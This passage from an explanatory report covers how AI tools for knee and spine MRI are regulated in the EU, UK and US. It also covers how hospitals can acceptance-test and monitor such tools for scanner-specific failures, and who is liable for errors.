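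Medical AI that needs a notified body counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so its makers must satisfy the Act as well as the MDR. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter direct obligations. The final compromise did not adopt that proposal, but it did delay the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published in July 2026, those duties apply from 2 August 2028.

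Three of the duties bear directly on joint MRI:

- **Data (Article 10).** Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the setting in which the system will be used. For MRI, that reasonably includes scanners and protocols.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The manufacturer must design the system so that users can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
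- **Deployers (Article 26).** A hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 14 alone is unlikely to be enough, because the clinicians in the Beijing experiment had been warned about wrong outputs and still followed some of them.

Products already on sale may not have to meet these duties in 2028. The Act has a grace period for existing systems, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, an older system has to comply only once its maker substantially changes it. However, providers and deployers of AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A public hospital therefore needs to know whether it counts as a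 public authority.

The rules may change again, because the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the MDR in December 2025.

Great Britain has its own device regulations, based on older European law and enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA accepts devices with a CE mark under the MDR until 30 June 2030, so a knee MRI product authorised in Europe can usually be sold in Great Britain once its maker has registered it. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use in Great Britain and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act.

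### Which products are authorised, and for what?

At least two CE-marked products analyse knee MRI for injuries. KEROS detects damage to ligaments, menisci and cartilage and drafts a report, according to *AI solution for diagnostic assistance for knee MRI*, published by its maker, Incepto Medical. Incepto also developed the ACL detector that was retrained on the Stanford and Croatian data. mdknee, from the German company mediaire, covers the same structures across more than 24 zones of the joint, according to its distributor, deepc.

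| Product | Authorisation | Function | Public details of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEROS (knee) | CE, Class IIa | Detects injuries, drafts a report | No regulator's summary |
| mdknee (knee) | CE, Class IIb | Labels, displays and quantifies damage | No regulator's summary |
| Chondral Quant (knee) | FDA, 2023 | Measures cartilage | Over 100 cases at 3 T, over 9 at 1.5 T, over 11 at 7 T |
| MuscleView 2.0 (muscles) | FDA, 2025 | Outlines muscle, bone and fat | Scanners from GE, Siemens, Philips, Canon and Toshiba |
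| RemedyLogic (lower back) | FDA, 2024 | Measures the spine | 200 examinations, 3 sites, listed by scanner model |
| MSKai (lower back) | FDA | Measures the spine | 238 examinations, 5 sites, listed by manufacturer |
| CoLumbo C-Spine (neck) | FDA, 2026 | Measures the spine | 95 examinations, no scanners or number of sites |

The details on Chondral Quant and MuscleView come from Innolitics, which republishes FDA summaries. DeepHealth (2026) announced a CE mark for LumbarMR in May 2026.

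None of the FDA-cleared products in the table reports a torn ligament or meniscus. The intended-use statement for the RemedyLogic reader excludes producing or recommending any diagnosis, and the statements for MSKai and CoLumbo C-Spine have similar wording. A hospital that used one of these products to rule out disease would be using it outside its authorisation. The FDA often clears new products, so a buyer should check its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, before concluding that none is cleared to detect knee tears.

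The two European knee products do similar work but are in different classes. One argument for the higher class is that a reported tear can lead to arthroscopy. Marketing can also go beyond a product's intended use. The intended use of mdknee is to label, display and quantify, but in Sectra's online marketplace entry, *mdknee*, the vendor promises that healthy patients will be "faster to rule out". Ruling out an injury is a diagnostic decision, so a buyer should ask for evidence on missed tears to support that claim.

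### What the public summaries reveal about scanners

The FDA publishes a summary, written by the manufacturer, for most devices it clears. Europe requires public summaries only for implants and Class III devices, so a hospital buying KEROS or mdknee has to ask the vendor for the test results.

RemedyLogic's summary is the most useful of those in the table because it lists every scanner model. Of the 200 test examinations, 158 came from 1.5 T scanners, 21 from one 3 T model and 21 from a 0.23 T model. The company met all its overall accuracy targets. Accuracy was also adequate in every subgroup, except that measurements of the dural sac (the sheath around the nerves in the spinal canal) fell short on Philips scanners and in the oldest patients.

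The authorised use nevertheless includes both groups. It is also unclear whether the make of scanner or the weak magnet caused the Philips result, because 21 of the 38 Philips examinations came from the 0.23 T machine. A hospital with a 1.5 T Philips scanner cannot tell from the summary whether the problem would affect its patients, and would have to measure this itself.

The other summaries are less useful to a buyer. MSKai's maker combines 1.5 T and 3 T scanners in one figure for each scanner manufacturer. Its summary also contains obvious errors. The average error for the angle at the lowest disc is given as 2.6 degrees, which is outside its own 95% interval of 1.58 to 2.45, and a paragraph on cybersecurity names a different company, Remedy Logic, as the one that complies. Chondral Quant's maker tested the program on slightly more cases from 7 T scanners, which few hospitals have, than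 from the common 1.5 T ones.

Incepto advertises KEROS as "compatible with all types of machines". This means that the software accepts images from every type of scanner, not that the company has measured its accuracy on each one.

### Authorisation is not proof that patients benefit

The FDA cleared RemedyLogic without requiring a human clinical study, and its maker did not carry one out. The agency accepted that the software's measurements were close enough to those of five radiologists. This comparison cannot show that doctors make better decisions with the measurements, let alone that patients have less pain.

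Incepto Medical lists studies of radiologists reading with KEROS, including a 2025 crossover study that compared results with arthroscopy. Those studies can show whether readers find more tears. To show a benefit to patients, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes with and without the system, such as how many patients have a needless arthroscopy or return to sport on a torn ligament. A hospital can reasonably install a system without such evidence if the system saves time and loses no accuracy, but the hospital should not tell patients that it improves their care.

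### The local acceptance test

In a 2024 joint statement, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advised departments to evaluate AI tools on their own data before use and to monitor them afterwards. The American College of Radiology runs a programme that recognises departments with an AI oversight group, an inventory of their AI tools and a system for monitoring them.

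For a knee classifier, the hospital should run the exact version it intends to install, with its final threshold, on consecutive examinations from its own scanners. Nobody treating the patients should see the output. The hospital can use archived examinations if the scanning protocol has not changed since they were done, which reduces the work from months to days.

The number of tears determines how precisely the test measures sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity $p$ and a margin of error $d$ at 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

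$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139$$

knees with a tear. If 15% of examinations show one, that takes about 930 consecutive examinations. At the private practice in Cologne, where 5.2% showed an ACL tear, it would take about 2,670. The 930 examinations would also include some 790 intact knees, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about two points.

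A hospital that stops at 930 will have fewer than 139 tears about half the time, so it should continue until it has 139. Even then, the result may be inconclusive. If the system finds 125 of the 139 tears, its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of 84% to 94%. A hospital that had decided in advance to accept nothing below 85% could not yet be sure that the system meets that minimum.

The 139 tears give one sensitivity estimate for the whole hospital, so a failure on one scanner can go unnoticed. Estimating sensitivity this precisely for every scanner would multiply the work, but a much smaller test can detect a serious failure. For example, the hospital could check 20 consecutive tears from each scanner and investigate if the system misses six or more. A system with 90% sensitivity would miss that many only about 1% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had dropped to 60% on that scanner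 would do so 87% of the time.

The hospital also needs correct answers for its test cases. The cheapest method is to compare the system's output with the original reports and have a specialist reread the disagreements, but this overlooks tears that both the system and the radiologist missed. Suppose there are 100 tears, the system and the radiologist each find 90, and both miss the same four. This method will count only 96 tears, so the system's sensitivity will appear to be 94% instead of 90%. The hospital can estimate how many tears both missed by having a specialist reread a random sample of the knees that both called intact.

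### Responsibilities once the system is in use

One named clinician, supported by a deputy, should be responsible for the system and have the authority to switch it off. A committee can choose the product, but one person needs to act the same day if, for example, a radiologist notices that the system has reported every knee from a new scanner as normal.

The department also needs a written rule for cases where the radiologist and the software disagree. One workable rule is that the radiologist's reading goes into the report, and a second radiologist who has not seen the software's output reviews the case if the disagreement could change the treatment. The rule should also cover who can see rejected output, because KEROS can store its draft report in the hospital's image archive as an extra series. A surgeon might open that draft and read about a tear that the radiologist had ruled out.

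An incident log is most useful if staff can search it for patterns. Each entry should include the software version, scanner, sequences, reconstruction method, the software's output, the radiologist's reading and the eventual diagnosis. If the scanner isn't recorded, staff may not notice that several missed tears came from the same machine. American hospitals must also report to the manufacturer when a device may have caused a serious injury, and to both the manufacturer and the FDA when it may have caused a death.

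### Retesting after a change

A new scanner, protocol, reconstruction method or classifier version can make the acceptance test out of date. If the classifier is updated, the hospital can run the new version on the stored acceptance cases and examine every knee where the result differs. Those cases can't be used to test a scanner change, because their images were acquired before it.

Scanner updates are becoming more frequent. GE HealthCare (2026) announced FDA clearance for Sonic DL for 2D imaging, a deep-learning reconstruction method that the company says can complete a knee examination in as little as 241 seconds. Clearance of the reconstruction software does not mean that anyone has tested a given knee classifier on its images.

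If an update changes only the reconstruction, radiographers can often process the same raw measurements with both the old and new methods, and the hospital can compare the classifier's outputs for the same knees. But this kind of update also shortens the scan, which changes the raw measurements. The hospital would then have to either ask some patients to agree to a second, slower scan or repeat the 20-tear check on new examinations.

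### Monitoring when the diagnosis arrives late or never

A system's accuracy can also drift when no one has changed the system, as equipment ages or the mix of patients shifts. To measure this drift, a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, but most patients never have surgery and the rest may wait months for it. Suppose a hospital scans 400 knees a month, 60 have a tear, and surgeons confirm 18 of those tears by arthroscopy. Collecting 139 confirmed tears would take almost eight months, and most would be tears that someone had already seen on MRI.

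The number of alarms is available immediately, and many monitoring programs track it. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the system should raise about 88 alarms a month at this hospital. The count would vary by chance but should stay between about 63 and 113 in nearly every month.

| Change | Expected alarms per month |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 70 |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 122 |
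| Tears become more common (25% of knees) | 120 |

The most dangerous change, a loss of a third of the system's sensitivity, would usually leave the number of alarms within the normal range. A busy ski season would trigger an investigation even though the system was working as before, and staff could not tell from the count alone whether false alarms had really risen. Counting alarms can therefore give early warning of a large change but cannot show that accuracy is stable.

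Software can also check image headers every day and flag examinations whose echo times, slice thickness or reconstruction version differ from those in the acceptance test. This detects a changed protocol before anyone has missed a tear, but it does not detect a change in the mix of patients.

The radiologist's report is the quickest substitute for a true diagnosis when checking the system, but radiologists who have seen the system's output tend to agree with it. Agreement may even rise as the system deteriorates if they come to rely on it more. The hospital should therefore track agreement for each scanner using only a random sample of scans that radiologists read before seeing the output.

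Rereading random "no tear" results is the most direct way to look for missed injuries, but it is slow. About 2% of those results at this hospital are wrong, so a specialist will find on average one missed tear for every 50 reread. Sampling more cases with scores just below the threshold would find more misses per hour, but some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong.

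Surgical results are still worth collecting, but hospitals should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up, such as six months after the scan. Otherwise the most recent months will seem to have the fewest missed tears, because fewer of those patients have had surgery yet.

### Who is liable for a mistake?

Courts have decided few cases about radiologists and AI, so much of the law is still uncertain. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a negligence claim against a doctor usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. Following the software is not a defence by itself. A radiologist who accepts software output that misses a tear plainly visible on the images may be liable, just as they would be if they had missed it without the software.

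A radiologist who overrules a correct output faces a different risk, because the record will show that a warning was on the screen. A patient's lawyer can use this even if many competent radiologists would also have rejected the warning. That may push radiologists to accept alarms they don't believe, leading to needless referrals. A short note of the reason, such as "striped appearance, fibres intact", protects the radiologist and helps the next doctor. Also asking radiologists for notes on a sample of cases where they agree with the output would avoid discouraging overrides.

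A hospital may be liable for its own decisions, such as using a lumbar measuring tool for diagnosis, skipping the acceptance test, or ignoring repeated incidents on one scanner. Its log could be used as evidence against it, but a hospital that keeps no log is harder to defend and more likely to repeat the mistake.

Manufacturers try to limit their share of liability through the intended-use statement. RemedyLogic's, for example, makes the user responsible for reviewing, verifying and correcting the measurements. The manufacturer may still be liable if the product is defective. In the United States, a 510(k) clearance generally does not block a patient's claim under state law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical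 complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one.

Responsibility for shortcut errors will be particularly hard to assign. The radiologist could not see the cause, the hospital may have had too few patients with tears to detect it, and the manufacturer may have tested the software in good faith on data with the same hidden correlation. A hospital can settle part of this before it signs the contract by requiring the vendor to disclose results for each scanner, announce every software change in advance and accept responsibility for failures within the stated intended use.
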